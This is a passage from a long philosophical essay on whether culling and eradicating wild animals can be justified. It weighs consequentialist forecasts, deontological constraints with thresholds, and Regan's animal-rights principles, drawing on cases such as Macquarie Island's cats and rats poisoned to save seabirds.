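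Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, attributed the damage to a trophic cascade, a chain of effects that passes down a food web when a predator disappears. They modelled the rabbit counts to find what had driven the increase, used satellite images to measure the change in the vegetation, and concluded that cats had been keeping rabbit numbers down.

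Dowding, Murphy and colleagues disagreed in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*. Managers had released the virus almost every year to keep the disease going, but supplies became irregular from 1999 and production then stopped. The rabbits had therefore lost two checks on their numbers, cats and the virus, at about the same time, but Bergstrom and colleagues' models treated the virus as simply present or absent. Dowding and colleagues added that rabbits had first established themselves when the island already had many cats, and that 2,000 adult females could produce almost 40,000 young a year, more than the cats could eat. They suggested four causes acting together: less virus, more food after twenty years of plant recovery, a changing climate and the loss of the cats.

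Bergstrom and colleagues replied in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*. The parks service had infected rabbits by shooting them with air-gun pellets soaked in the virus, and had recorded the hits. Using these records for 1991 to 2006, Bergstrom and colleagues estimated that the absence of cats accounted for about 20,000 extra rabbits on one set of counts and about 40,000 on another, while the number of hits had little effect on rabbit numbers. They also argued that rabbits could have spread despite the cats in the nineteenth century because seabirds were far more plentiful then, so the cats had other things to eat.

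The reply makes it more likely that the cats had a large effect on rabbit numbers, but it doesn't settle how large. The new analysis assumes that the virus was equally effective every year until 2002 and nearly useless from 2003. It also treats cats as either present or absent, although managers had been reducing their numbers since 1985. The island lost its cats and its supply of virus within a few years of each other, so it is hard to separate the two effects with much confidence using sixteen years of rabbit counts.

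To a consequentialist, the cause makes little difference in one respect, because the forecast depended on a supplier the managers did not control, whichever side is right about the cats. The managers had foreseen that rabbits might increase and had budgeted for the virus to prevent it, but they had not foreseen that a laboratory would stop making the virus.

Neither side said the managers should have left the cats alone. Cats had helped wipe out two species of land bird, and a 1977 study estimated that they killed about 60,000 seabirds a year. Grey petrels were breeding on the island again by May 2000, after an absence of more than 80 years. Dowding and colleagues also argued that managers could not have removed all the invasive species at once, because nobody then had a way to clear rabbits and rodents from an island that size.

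Later the Australian and Tasmanian governments paid about 24 million Australian dollars to remove the rabbits, rats and mice together. Hindustan Times' *In 2000, cats were eradicated from Macquarie Island* (2026) reports that the work was complete by 2014. Blue petrels, which had survived only on offshore rocks, returned to the main island and increased by an estimated 14% a year. By 2018 there were about 5,588 breeding pairs, though still in a limited area. The growth began after the cats were gone, so the later removals can't explain all of it.

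Someone judging the cat eradication in 2009 would have seen an island stripped of vegetation and a large bill, while by 2018 they would have seen petrels spreading and no rabbits. The later judgment is better informed, but it covers several eradications, and the governments could have removed the rabbits and rodents without killing the cats. To judge the killing of the cats alone, we would need to know what Macquarie would look like today with cats but no rabbits, which nobody knows.

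Removing a predator can also have unexpected effects through native predators. In New Zealand, managers removed ship rats from several islands in the early 2000s. The rats had probably been eating the eggs and chicks of the weka, a flightless native bird that preys on seabird nests. *Effects of a native avian predator (weka; Gallirallus australis) and colony density* reports that sooty shearwaters on one of these islands had a breeding success of 81% in 2003, when rats were still there, and 62% after the rats were gone. Weka may have become a greater danger to the shearwaters, but two seasons of data can't show this because conditions at sea also change breeding success from year to year.

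### Killing a few to save many of the same species

The eradications killed one species to help others. Wildlife managers also kill some members of a species to protect the rest, and the predictions in these cases are much harder to check. In *Can killing individual, wild animals directly protect their population?*, Treves, Markosyan and Paquet (2026) examine the causal claims behind this practice by asking what would have to be true for it to work. They collected no new data.

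They distinguish a direct path from an indirect one. On the direct path, the animal threatens others of its species, so its death removes the threat. On the indirect path, its death produces something that protects the survivors, such as a hunting fee or greater tolerance among farmers. Treves and colleagues looked for conditions under which the direct path could work and found four candidates.

Disease is the clearest case. If one animal is spreading a deadly infection, killing it could save many others. But managers would have to pick out the infected animals, or at least save more healthy animals than they kill. Wisconsin's policy for chronic wasting disease, a fatal brain disease of deer, was to kill deer whether or not they were infected. Vaccination might also work better against some diseases, so managers would need to compare the two.

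Another candidate for killing is an animal that kills its own kind, such as a male bear that kills cubs. Treves and colleagues think such animals rarely endanger a whole population, because the killers usually leave more offspring than their rivals. This argument is weak, because a trait can spread while the population that carries it shrinks. The research they cite is better support. It found that bouts of cannibalism and infanticide tend to die down before a population disappears. One writer had suggested that hunting male grizzly bears would protect cubs, but researchers studying bears in Scandinavia found the opposite.

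The third condition is starvation or thirst, the usual justification for culling a crowded herd. Treves and colleagues object that if each death lets only one other animal live, people are just choosing which animals survive. They conclude that the animal killed must use more of the scarce resource than the animals its death would save.

That condition seems too strict. Suppose 100 deer face a winter with enough food for 60. If they share it equally, the food runs out before spring and all 100 die. If hunters shoot 40 in the autumn, the other 60 live, although none of the dead deer would have eaten more than its share. But if the strongest deer eat first, 60 will survive without a cull, so shooting 40 saves none. Whether a cull increases the number of survivors therefore depends partly on how a particular herd divides scarce food, which managers would have to find out. They would also have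 to ask whether more deer would survive if they opened up more land or provided more food instead.

The last condition is that the surviving animals come to fear people. Killing one animal that raids crops might teach others to keep away from people, who would then have less reason to kill them. Treves and colleagues point out that this path is indirect. The survivors have to notice the killing, learn the right lesson from it or inherit greater caution, and then still avoid being killed themselves. Other deer may learn nothing when one is shot from far away.

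So most claims that killing protects a species depend on the indirect path. Hunting revenue is the best-known example, and the evidence on it comes from Texas and Africa. Each extra step adds another way for the forecast to be wrong. If a plan needs three things to happen, each with an independent 80% chance, it has about a 51% chance of working.

Some of these plans make the problem worse. Treves and colleagues cite several studies which inferred that more livestock died after people killed large predators to protect herds. These studies are about livestock, so they are not direct evidence about saving wolves or cougars. But governments often defend killing a few predators by arguing that it will make farmers more tolerant of the rest, and farmers who lose more animals are unlikely to become more tolerant.

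Trials could settle some of these questions, but researchers have very rarely tested killing against a non-lethal method. They have run numerous randomised trials of non-lethal ways to keep predators from livestock. Experiments on killing, such as those on British badgers and cattle tuberculosis, tend to compare it with doing nothing. A manager deciding whether to shoot wolves or buy guard dogs will therefore find little evidence comparing the two.

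Treves and colleagues state their view that individual animals have interests that deserve moral consideration. Their causal argument doesn't rely on that view, so a reader who suspects bias can still check it.

### When uncertainty supports a rule

A consequentialist might respond to this uncertainty by adopting a rule against killing wild animals instead of judging each case. John and Sebo's distinction between what makes an act right and how people should decide leaves room for such a rule. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify it, because an expected-value calculation already allows for the chance of failure, and leaving animals alone has uncertain results too. If managers had spared the cats on Macquarie because they couldn't foresee everything, the cats would have gone on killing petrels.

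What could justify the rule is a record of mistakes. Suppose an agency approves a cull whenever its staff expect more good than harm, and they are right in a proportion *p* of cases. Call the average net gain when they are right *G* and the average net loss when they are wrong *L*. Each approved cull then produces, on average,

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Gains and losses are measured against leaving the animals alone, so a rule against culling produces neither. The rule does better than culling whenever *p*, the chance that the agency is right, is less than *L*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the typical gain and *L* the typical loss. If gains and losses are the same size, the rule is better when the agency is wrong more than half the time. If a typical gain is nine times a typical loss, the rule is better only when the agency is wrong more than nine times in ten.

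The agency's staff might be wrong more often than they realise, even if they are honest and as likely to underestimate a cull's net benefit as to overestimate it. If twenty possible culls would each do exactly as much harm as good, the staff's estimates of net benefit would scatter around zero, and they would approve the culls that looked best. Those culls would all turn out worse than predicted, because only error made them look better than the others.

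The evidence doesn't support a single rule for all killing. Removing introduced mammals from islands usually works, and native species often gain a lot, so a consequentialist who values those species should not adopt a rule against it. The case for a rule against killing predators to make people more tolerant of them is much stronger, since that approach needs several steps to go right and some studies suggest it backfires. For culls of crowded herds, the answer may differ from herd to herd.

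Unlike a complete ban, a milder rule, such as turning down culls with only a slim expected gain or trying a non-lethal method first, would allow trials that compare killing with the alternatives. Without those trials, nobody would learn if a ban was too strict.

Any rule of this kind depends on how often people make mistakes. Suppose researchers show in trials that every mouse on Gough will eat a new bait and no bird will touch it. A consequentialist who had opposed poisoning the mice only because such projects go wrong would no longer have a reason to oppose it. Someone who accepts a constraint against killing animals would have no reason to change their mind, because their objection doesn't depend on the risk that the poison might fail.

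## How a constraint against killing works

Anyone who accepts a constraint against killing animals has to say which acts it forbids and whether anything can override it. Philosophers developed most of the possible answers by thinking about killing people, and only later asked how far those answers apply to animals such as deer and mice.

### Goals and side constraints

The American philosopher Robert Nozick applied the distinction between goals and constraints to rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He called a theory that aims for the fewest rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights", because it still judges by a total but counts violations instead of happiness. Nozick treated rights as side constraints, his term for deontic constraints.

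Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* explains the difference with a sheriff who can prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people, but only by executing one innocent person. A sheriff whose goal is to minimize wrongful killings must carry out the execution, since one wrongful killing is fewer than ten. A sheriff who treats the person's right not to be killed as a side constraint may call for help, hide the person or plead with the crowd, but may not carry out the execution.

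A utilitarian would probably say that no real sheriff could be sure the execution would calm the mob, or that the fraud would stay secret. But if the facts are as described, the utilitarian accepts that the execution is right because it saves more lives than it takes.

The ranger who could save five elephants from poachers by shooting one is in the sheriff's position. The managers of the invented island are not, because mice are not moral agents and cannot wrong a chick by eating it. If animals have a right not to be killed, poisoning the island violates it 102,000 times and prevents no violations. Someone who wanted to minimise deaths would still poison the mice. But like a constraint, the goal of minimising violations would stop the managers, as long as only people can violate rights.

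### The paradox of deontology

If killing is bad enough to forbid, it seems odd to forbid one killing that would prevent five others. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) reduces it to a simple case. Unless one person harms one victim, five other people will each do the same harm to five other victims, who deserve it no more than the first. The person has no other option, and the choice has no other morally important consequences.

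Scheffler agrees that many people feel the first person should hold back, but he wants a reason for the feeling and could not find a good one. He found it much easier to explain why people need not always bring about the best outcome, since they have their own projects and attachments and morality can leave room for them. On that view, a warden who has grown fond of a herd may decline to cull it, even if the cull would be for the best. But this permission to decline would not forbid a warden without that attachment from doing the shooting.

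The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that the paradox relies on a consequentialist assumption, that we can always ask which total outcome is better. She held that this question has no clear meaning where justice forbids an act, so someone who refuses to act unjustly has not chosen the worse outcome. In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Scheffler (1985) replied that the puzzle needs no ranking of outcomes. It arises for anyone who thinks it would be preferable if no such killings happened and sees that fewer will happen if they act. Anyone who wants something achieved normally has reason to choose the option that achieves it better, and this principle is part of ordinary good sense rather than specific to consequentialism.

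One answer is that the rule covers only each person's own acts. It requires the ranger not to kill elephants, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the total number of killings down, so a ranger who refuses to shoot has not broken it. But suppose a farmer has set snares that are about to kill five elephants, regrets it, and can turn the herd back only by shooting a sixth. If the rule required each person to kill as few elephants as possible, the farmer should shoot, since that would kill one elephant instead of five. To forbid the shot, the rule has to apply to each act of killing separately, not to the person's total.

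Scheffler objects to this answer because people who believe in constraints do not think killing matters only to the killer. If the amount of killing did not matter morally, it would be hard to explain why someone should refrain from killing when it would benefit them. But if every killing is morally bad, each person's duty not to kill seems to get its force from that badness, and it is strange that the duty can then require someone to let more killings happen. The answer therefore describes how a constraint works but does not justify it.

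A second answer appeals to the victim's moral status. Nozick held that people are ends in themselves and may not be used as means without their consent. If the sheriff may execute the stranger to prevent murders, then anyone may be used in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes this status as inviolability, which nobody would have if others were permitted to kill them even to protect other people's rights.

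Scheffler's challenge takes a new form here. If using a person as a means is so terrible, five such uses are worse than one. But a defender can reply that a person's inviolability consists in what others are permitted to do to them, so a killer does not reduce it. The ten people killed by the mob would still have their inviolability, even though the mob ignored it, whereas a rule that allowed the execution would take it away from all eleven.

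I think that reply meets Scheffler's objection, but it does not establish that people have this standing rather than some other. In *The Rights Objection*, MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) imagine six people, one of whom could be killed to save the other five. The six must choose whether to allow the killing before they know which of them would be killed. All six would allow it, because each would then have a five in six chance of survival instead of one in six. Someone who values inviolability has to explain why it matters more than this better chance of survival.

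Alec Walen (1995), in *Doing, Allowing, and Disabling*, offers a third answer. In his main case, a madman will kill five hostages unless you kill a woman he once saw on television. All six have a right not to be killed, but Walen thinks you respect the hostages' right simply by not killing them yourself. On his view, you are therefore choosing between five claims to be rescued and one claim not to be killed. He holds that a claim not to be harmed weighs much more than a claim to be helped.

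His reason is that people who run their own lives also bear their own luck. If two people each invest $1,000 and one gains $500 while the other loses $500, the loser has no right to the winner's profit. If the hostages could be saved at the woman's expense, everyone's welfare would in effect belong to a common pool. MacAskill and colleagues would call this reasoning biased towards the status quo, since it is only luck that the woman is safe and the hostages are not. The investment comparison also fits animals badly, because a mouse never chose its risks. The simpler idea that an animal's life is its own, and not a resource for others to use, may still apply.

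### Which deaths the rule covers

Walen's answer relies on a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. A ranger who shoots a deer in autumn kills it. A ranger who leaves a crowded herd alone, expecting some deer to starve in February, allows them to die. A constraint against killing forbids the shooting but does not cover letting deer starve, which has to be judged in some other way. The same distinction explains why the sheriff faces no conflict of duties, since on Nozick's view people are forbidden to kill but not required to stop others from killing.

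Wildlife managers often face cases near the boundary between doing harm and allowing it. Suppose an agency has fed a herd of elk every winter for decades and then stops. Withdrawing help looks like allowing harm, but the agency also created the dependence that makes the elk starve. Introduced species raise a similar problem. The people who manage an island today did not bring the mice that kill the chicks, so if they do nothing, they merely allow the chicks to die. But if we think of people collectively as having brought the mice, leaving them there looks more like continuing to do harm.

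The other distinction is between intending a death and foreseeing it. When conservationists poisoned the rats on Hawadax Island, 320 gulls also died. The managers may have expected to lose some gulls, but the plan depended on killing the rats and would have worked better if the gulls had ignored the bait. Many people who accept constraints apply them strictly to deaths that are part of the plan and less strictly to side effects.

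Killing an animal as a side effect still needs justifying. In *Constraints and Animals*, an extract from his 1974 book, Nozick imagines someone who enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but the only place to swing it has a cow standing in the way. The batter takes no pleasure in smashing the cow's skull, and the death adds nothing to the fun. Nozick asks whether that makes it all right, and it plainly doesn't.

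The managers might also use the distinction to argue that they intend only an island without mice and merely foresee that the mice will die. If that argument were acceptable, the rule would forbid almost nothing. The natural reply is that the bait removes mice only by killing them, so their deaths are the means. Selling hunts is a clearer case of intended killing, because the hunter pays for the death itself.

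The two distinctions together give four kinds of death:

| | The managers cause the death | The managers let it happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | Mice eat poisoned bait. | A warden leaves a sick deer untreated, hoping it will die before it infects others. |
| **Foreseen** | Gulls eat the bait too. | Mice eat chicks on an island where nobody intervenes. |

Nearly every constraint against killing covers the mice in the top left cell. People who believe in constraints don't have to forbid what is in the bottom right cell, which is why leaving an island alone looks innocent. They disagree about the other two cells.

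### How much good overrides the rule

Absolutists hold that no benefit can justify breaking the constraint. Others think it gives way at some threshold. In *Deontology, Governmental Action, and the Distributive Exemption* (1998), Tim Stelzig gives the example of a terrorist about to launch nuclear missiles at China who can be stopped only by killing several innocent hostages. Stelzig thinks killing the hostages would be undeniably permissible. Nozick left open whether constraints yield when the alternative is "catastrophic moral horror".

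For killing animals, a threshold can take the form of a ratio. If *k* is the number of animals killed and *D* the number of comparable deaths prevented, the killing is permitted only if

*D* ≥ *T* × *k*.

*T* is the threshold. Someone who only counts deaths sets it at 1, and an absolutist sets it at infinity. The formula gives a necessary condition, so managers who meet it may still have to show that no gentler method would work. The formula also differs from a rule that allows killing only to prevent a catastrophe. With *T* at 8, a warden could kill one mouse to save eight chicks, even though losing the chicks would not be a catastrophe.

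On the invented island the poison is expected to prevent 850,000 chick deaths and to kill 102,000 animals, a ratio of about 8.3 to 1. The managers may go ahead if *T* is 8 and must not if it is 9. The verdict also depends on how they count:

- If managers may count only the deaths the poison prevents beyond those the fence would, the ratio is 750,000 to 102,000, or about 7.4.
- If six in ten of the rescued chicks would have died young anyway, it is 3.3.
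- If the poison works, it turns out to be 9.8, and if it fails it is zero. Someone who thinks a constraint should look at results and not at odds cannot tell beforehand whether the poisoning is allowed.

The ratio depends most on how many years of benefits managers count. The expected number of chicks saved is 17,000 a year, so the ratio rises by one every six years. Managers who look 50 years ahead get 8.3, and managers who look 600 years ahead get 100. If the benefits last forever, the ratio eventually exceeds any finite threshold, so a constraint with such a threshold forbids nothing to planners who look far enough ahead. But if there is a 3% chance each year that mice return, the ratio never rises above about 5.4, however far ahead the managers look. Long periods cause the same problem in the test case, where the hunting to be prevented might otherwise go on for centuries.

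A cull with a high overall ratio can also include killing that does little good. Suppose shooting 40 deer would prevent 200 later deaths, but shooting the first 20 would prevent 180 of them. The whole cull has a ratio of 5 to 1, but its second half has a ratio of 1 to 1. If *T* is 4, the hunters may shoot only the first 20 deer. An eradication can't be divided like this.

MacAskill and colleagues make two objections to thresholds. Any particular number looks arbitrary, since nothing seems to change between saving eight individuals and saving nine. And if it is wrong to use one individual for the sake of five, the same reason should make it wrong to use one for the sake of a million.

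Walen's theory suggests an answer to the second objection. He weighs the combined claims of everyone who would benefit from an act against the claims of those it would harm. If one animal's claim not to be killed weighs as much as eight claims to be rescued, then *T* is 8, and the same reasoning that forbids killing one to save five permits killing one to save ten. Nozick could not give this answer, because he denied that one life can be weighed against others at all. It also does not answer the first objection, because nobody has a way to measure the weights. That may be tolerable, since people can judge clear cases without knowing the exact threshold, just as they can tell that a man with two hairs is bald and a man with fifty thousand is not.

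Absolutists don't have to choose a number, but they have trouble with risk. MacAskill and colleagues describe a procedure that is certain to save millions of people and has a tiny chance of killing one. An absolutist seems committed to forbidding it, and to forbidding fences, since a deer might get caught in one and die. Absolutists can avoid this by limiting the rule to intended deaths, but then the distinction between intending a death and foreseeing it matters much more to them than to anyone else.

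### How strong the rule is for animals

Nozick considered a view he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", in which no constraint protects animals. It forbids sacrificing a human being for the benefit of others but allows sacrificing an animal if the total benefit exceeds the loss. If we count only deaths, *T* is 1 for animals, and the view easily permits the island plan.

Nozick called the slogan "too minimal" and argued against it, though people often quote it as his own position. If people always gained more from using an animal than the animal lost, the view would allow them to use animals almost without limit. It would also protect people too rigidly, since nobody could cause a person slight discomfort to spare 10,000 animals from agony. And it appears to allow painless killing as long as another, equally happy animal takes the dead one's place. Roughly this kind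 of replacement happens in a crowded herd, where a deer shot in autumn leaves more food for a fawn that might otherwise have starved.

Josh Milburn (2017), in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals*, accepts that the slogan was not Nozick's settled view, and suggests that its defenders should start with Jeff McMahan's three-tiered account of why killing is wrong. They would have to explain what people have that animals lack. Nozick proposed the ability to shape one's life by an overall plan. Essential Scholars (2022) explains that his side constraints protect this ability and that he thought it gave a life meaning.

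This leaves out infants and some adults as well as deer, but it may let some animals in. Milburn suggests that a cow's affection for her calf could make her life meaningful to a degree, though he grants that she may be unable to choose a plan for her life. Hugo Tavera Villegas goes further in *La ley Conan*, arguing that animals can have meaningful lives and so can have rights. This stretches Nozick's idea a good deal, since he tied constraints to choosing a life, not just to having attachments.

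A constraint could instead protect animals, but less strongly than it protects people. In *Difficulties with the Strong Animal Rights Position* (1987), Mary Anne Warren holds that every sentient animal has rights, and that the strength of the reasons needed to override them depends on how likely the animal is to be sentient and how sophisticated its mind is. No sentient being should be killed without good reason, but a reason good enough for killing a mouse may not be good enough for killing an elephant. On this view, *T* has a different value for each kind of animal.

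Warren justifies the difference by arguing that people can settle conflicts by reasoning with each other. She says we "cannot negotiate a treaty" with feral cats and foxes to stop them preying on endangered species, so we sometimes have to harm them, although we must always try to avoid it. In later work she accepted hunting introduced animals when nothing else would protect native ones, but thought it virtually never permissible to treat apes, elephants or dolphins in ways that would violate a human being's rights.

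Aaron Simmons (2007), in *A Critique of Mary Anne Warren's Weak Animal Rights View*, objects that Warren compares the wrong cases. To find out whether rats have weaker rights than people, we should imagine people who endanger us as rats do and whom we also cannot reason with. Simmons describes someone who has jumped into another dimension, where their presence will kill us and we cannot communicate with them. If we could survive only by destroying that dimension, he thinks it would be permissible to do so in self-defence. If so, we can kill disease-carrying rats for the same reason, and their rights could still be as strong as ours.

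I find this convincing against Warren's argument, but not against her conclusion. Our inability to reason with an animal explains why a conflict turns violent, but it does not show that the animal's life matters less. Something else could still make its life matter less. Simmons's own account also offers conservationists less than it first seems to. Even if self-defence extends to defending others, so that a manager may shoot a cat that is stalking a bilby, it would not obviously cover poisoning every mouse on an island, including those that live on seeds and have never attacked a chick.

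Shelly Kagan offers another basis for the constraint in *How to Count Animals* (2019). He argues that moral status comes in degrees and depends on psychological capacities. Animals have some capacity to act on preferences about how their lives go, so they have some protection against being harmed for the greater good, but that protection is easier to override than a person's. The threshold for overriding it would be low for a mouse and much higher for a chimpanzee. If status also affects how much a death prevented should count, the managers would need a second weight in the formula, and killing mice to save albatrosses might be easier to justify than the reverse.

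Kagan's view avoids Simmons's objection because it appeals to what animals are like, not to their conflicts with people. The usual objection to Kagan's view is that people's capacities differ too. If mice rank below chimpanzees because of their minds, some human beings seem to rank below others, and all of us would rank below aliens with sufficiently superior minds. Kagan suggests that a practical morality might recognise only a few broad levels, so that ordinary differences between people do not affect their status. This answers much of the objection, but human beings with the most severe cognitive disabilities remain a hard case.

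The last possibility is that animals have a right to life as strong as ours, as Simmons argues. Most people who would not let a surgeon kill one patient to save five would also refuse if it saved eight or nine. If the same threshold applies to mice, it forbids the island plan on every count given above, along with almost any eradication that is not expected to save many times more animals than it kills.

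Warren's main objection to a right this strong is that nobody could live by it. In many climates people can hardly avoid swatting mosquitoes and exterminating cockroaches, and if we grant the right to every creature that might qualify, we will have duties we cannot carry out. A defender can reply that the right belongs only to animals with fairly complex minds, but then has to draw a sharp line between animals with a full right to life and animals with none. Warren thinks no such line exists, since self-awareness and the ability to anticipate the future seem to come in degrees.

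Many people would also find it hard to believe that a warden may not shoot one rat to save a hundred albatross chicks. Defenders of equal rights can say that this reaction reflects a habit of thinking little of rats. That could be true, but their own case against killing one patient to save five also rests on a reaction, and they need to explain why that reaction is more trustworthy. Tom Regan, whose theory is the best-known version of the equal-rights view, does not use a threshold to settle such cases.

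## The animal rights view applied to culls

Regan's theory forbids most culls, but it includes two principles for choosing whom to harm when some harm is unavoidable. Some defenders of lethal control argue that one of them permits killing rats to save seabirds, and that people who believe in animal rights should therefore accept more killing than they do. Whether they are right depends on details of the theory that short summaries tend to leave out.

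### Rights and respect

Regan calls an animal a subject-of-a-life if it has beliefs, desires, memories, emotions and some sense of its own future, and if its life can go well or badly for it. When he set out the theory in *The Case for Animal Rights* in 1983, he applied it to mentally normal mammals aged a year or more. In a new preface to the book, Regan (2004) explains that he drew the line there because these animals qualify wherever the exact boundary lies. He never meant to exclude all other animals, and he later argued that birds very probably qualify and that fish may. Few wild mice live for a year, and a seabird chick is not a mammal, so the 1983 line does not clearly protect most of the animals on the invented island. The argument about rats and seabirds works only if both have rights, so we assume here that they do.

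Every subject-of-a-life has what Regan calls inherent value. This is the value of the individual itself, and it doesn't depend on how happy, clever or useful the individual is. A sick raccoon may have a worse life than a healthy one, but both have the same inherent value as a person.

The respect principle requires people to treat individuals in ways that respect their inherent value. Abbate (2018), in *Harming (Respectfully) Some to Benefit Others*, distinguishes two ways of breaking it. People treat an animal as a resource when they act as if harming it did not matter morally, as factory farms do. They treat it as a mere receptacle when they count its pleasures and pains but think a better total for everyone justifies harming it. A utilitarian manager who regrets each deer's death, but shoots the deer because doing so produces a better total, treats them as receptacles.

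Regan uses the respect principle to derive a duty not to harm subjects-of-a-life. The right to respectful treatment is absolute, but the right not to be harmed is prima facie, meaning that other moral considerations can override it. Killing is a harm even when painless, because it takes away every satisfaction the animal would have had. Regan would therefore reject Hampton and colleagues' assumption that a marksman's clean shot does not harm a kangaroo's welfare.

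### When some harm is unavoidable

One kind of exception is what Regan calls a prevention case, in which an innocent individual will be harmed whatever anyone does, even if they do nothing. In his example, a cave-in traps fifty-one miners. Rescuers can free fifty of them with explosives, but the blast will kill the other. They could instead save that one by killing the fifty, and if they do nothing, all fifty-one will die. Regan holds that they should kill the one.

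The miniride principle, short for "minimize overriding", covers such cases. If we must override the rights of either a few innocent individuals or many, and each would suffer a comparable harm, we should override the rights of the few. Regan adds the qualification "special considerations aside", which matters for islands.

The worse-off principle applies when the harms are not comparable. If the harm to the few would leave them worse off than any of the many would otherwise be, we should override the rights of the many. Regan uses invented numbers to show how this differs from minimising total harm. We can harm one individual, A, severely, harm a thousand others slightly, or do nothing, in which case all of them suffer.

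| Option | Total harm | Worst harm to any individual |
|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 125 | 125 |
| Harm the thousand | 1,000 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 1,125 | 125 |

Someone who wants the smallest total harm would harm A rather than the thousand. Regan would harm the thousand, because he thinks it would be grossly unfair to ruin A's life to spare each of the others a small loss.

The number of individuals harmed makes no difference when Regan's worse-off principle applies. Regan thinks the harm of death depends on how many opportunities for satisfaction it takes away, and that people normally lose more than dogs do. In his 1983 book, he imagines a lifeboat that can carry only four survivors and says we should throw a million dogs overboard to save four people.

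### Wild animals and species

Regan wanted wildlife managers to do much less than they do. *Wildlife Rights and Human Obligations* (Kapembwa, 2017) quotes his description of managers as "neither accountants nor managers of felicity in nature". He thought their main job was to let animals be and protect them from human hunters, and that the total suffering wild animals cause one another was not their concern.

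In the 1983 book, Regan is just as definite that a species has no rights, not even a right to survive, because it is not an individual. Nor does an animal gain any extra claim by being one of the last of its kind. Regan imagines a choice between saving the last two members of an endangered species and saving one animal of a common species who would lose more by dying. He would save the single animal, even if the alternative were saving the last million members of the other species.

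He does not object to protecting endangered species. A poacher who shoots a rhino wrongs that rhino, and that is reason enough to stop poaching. But a species' rarity is no reason to kill other animals. On this view the British cull of ruddy ducks was wrong, because it did so little for individual animals. Killing feral pigs to protect Hawaii's rainforest, a case Anderson discusses alongside Australia's rabbits, would be wrong too, since plants have no rights. Rats on seabird islands are a harder case, since the birds they kill may have rights too.

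### Killing a few rats to save many seabirds

Bobier and Allen (2022), in *Compassionate Conservation is indistinguishable from traditional forms of conservation in practice*, argue that the miniride principle applies to much of conservation. Regan expected forced choices between harms to be rare, but Bobier and Allen think conservationists face them regularly. For example, a manager may have to choose between poisoning rats and letting them eat nestlings. When the harms are comparable and the nestlings outnumber the rats, the principle seems to favour killing the rats.

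Feral goats can strip an island of vegetation until the other animals starve, and eventually the goats do too. On one such island, Allen and other researchers released two dingoes to kill about 300 goats. Bobier and Allen describe this as overriding the rights of the goats and dingoes in favour of the countless other animals that lived there.

*Ethical arguments that support intentional animal killing*, a 2025 review by Allen and a large group of colleagues, sets out the argument in numbered premises. The premises are that people may kill some animals when this prevents the death and suffering of many more, and that killing sometimes does prevent this, as when a small number of rats would otherwise kill many more seabirds. The conclusion is that people may kill in those cases. The review suggests that Regan's principles can also support recreational hunting.

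This version leaves out an important feature of the mine case. The man killed by the explosion would have died anyway, whereas the rats are in no danger until someone poisons them. *How to Help when It Hurts* (Abbate 2016) describes a prevention case as one in which the individual we harm would come to harm even if we did not act. Bobier and Allen partly recognise this. In their table of examples, the principle "may permit" killing rodents if this would prevent the deaths of rodents as well as nestlings. That condition would seldom hold, because rodents can usually live on seeds, plants and insects after the seabirds have gone.

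Defenders of the argument could reply that Regan's definition is looser, and requires only that some innocent individual will be harmed whatever happens, not that it be the same one. That reading covers the rats, but it also seems to cover a surgeon who could save five people by killing one healthy patient, the kind of killing Regan designed his theory to rule out. An innocent person will die whatever the surgeon does, the harms are comparable, and killing the patient would mean fewer deaths.

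The two cases differ because the surgeon uses the patient's body, while the managers make no use of the rats and kill them because they endanger the chicks. This is a better defence of the poisoning, but it relies on the rats being threats, not on there being few of them.

An innocent threat is someone who endangers others without being to blame, such as a toddler who has picked up a loaded gun. Regan treats defence against innocent threats separately from prevention cases. A rat that eats chicks fits the description well enough. But, like Simmons's appeal to self-defence, this argument does not justify killing rats that leave chicks alone, or the other birds that eat the bait. Managers would have to defend those deaths by returning to the miniride principle, which is hard to apply to animals that were not already in danger.

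The principle applies much better to a starving herd. If every deer will die before spring unless hunters shoot some of them, the ones they shoot would have died anyway, as in the mine. Bobier and Allen make a similar argument about kangaroos, though they appeal to the worse-off principle. A rights theorist who opposes every cull is therefore stricter than Regan's principles require. But the argument fails if the strongest deer would survive without a cull, because hunters may then kill deer that would have lived. Abbate cites Brian Luke's claim that wildlife agencies deliberately enlarge deer herds for hunters by feeding deer and killing their predators. Where that is true, the agency itself caused the emergency that the cull is meant to solve.

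#### Harms that no moral agent causes

The miniride principle can apply to predation even though rats are not moral agents and cannot violate rights. A cave-in violates no rights either, and Regan still uses the principle to decide what the rescuers should do. The lack of a moral agent matters mainly because it removes the duty of justice to help. Regan thinks justice requires us to assist victims of injustice, and a sheep killed by a wolf is not one. Katz (2025), in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, thinks we do have a duty to reduce natural suffering, but bases it on principles such as beneficence, not on a theory of rights.

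People brought the rats, however, so perhaps they wronged the seabirds and owe them help. That would support Bobier and Allen's case for intervening but undermine their use of the miniride principle, because Abbate reads Regan as excluding the principle where injustice created the conflict. If nobody wronged the birds, though, managers have no duty of justice to save them.

That dilemma is not quite decisive. Regan wrote that past violations "make a moral difference" to how his principles apply, which is weaker than saying that the principles never apply. And sailors who accidentally let rats ashore may have been careless without violating anyone's rights.

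#### From an emergency to a programme

Peter Singer argued that if Regan would throw a dog out of a lifeboat to save people, he should also accept experiments on a dog to cure them. Regan replied that nobody is in the lifeboat because of a rights violation, whereas researchers violate an animal's right to respect as soon as they bring it into a laboratory for human benefit.

An eradication should worry a rights theorist because the managers expose rats to a new danger in order to protect others. This is as true of the first island as of the hundredth. Planning and repetition do not themselves condemn an eradication, since a mine rescue team may also plan its work and face the same terrible choice many times. An eradication is also not much like an experiment, because nobody exploits the rats.

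#### Whether this is just counting lives

The review acknowledges that Regan's principles "overlap strongly" with consequentialism. When deaths are comparable and unavoidable, the miniride principle gives the same answer as counting them, as would a threshold of 1. The principle differs from consequentialism in giving no weight to the 4.25 million mouse births that the poisoning is expected to prevent, because an animal that never exists has no rights.

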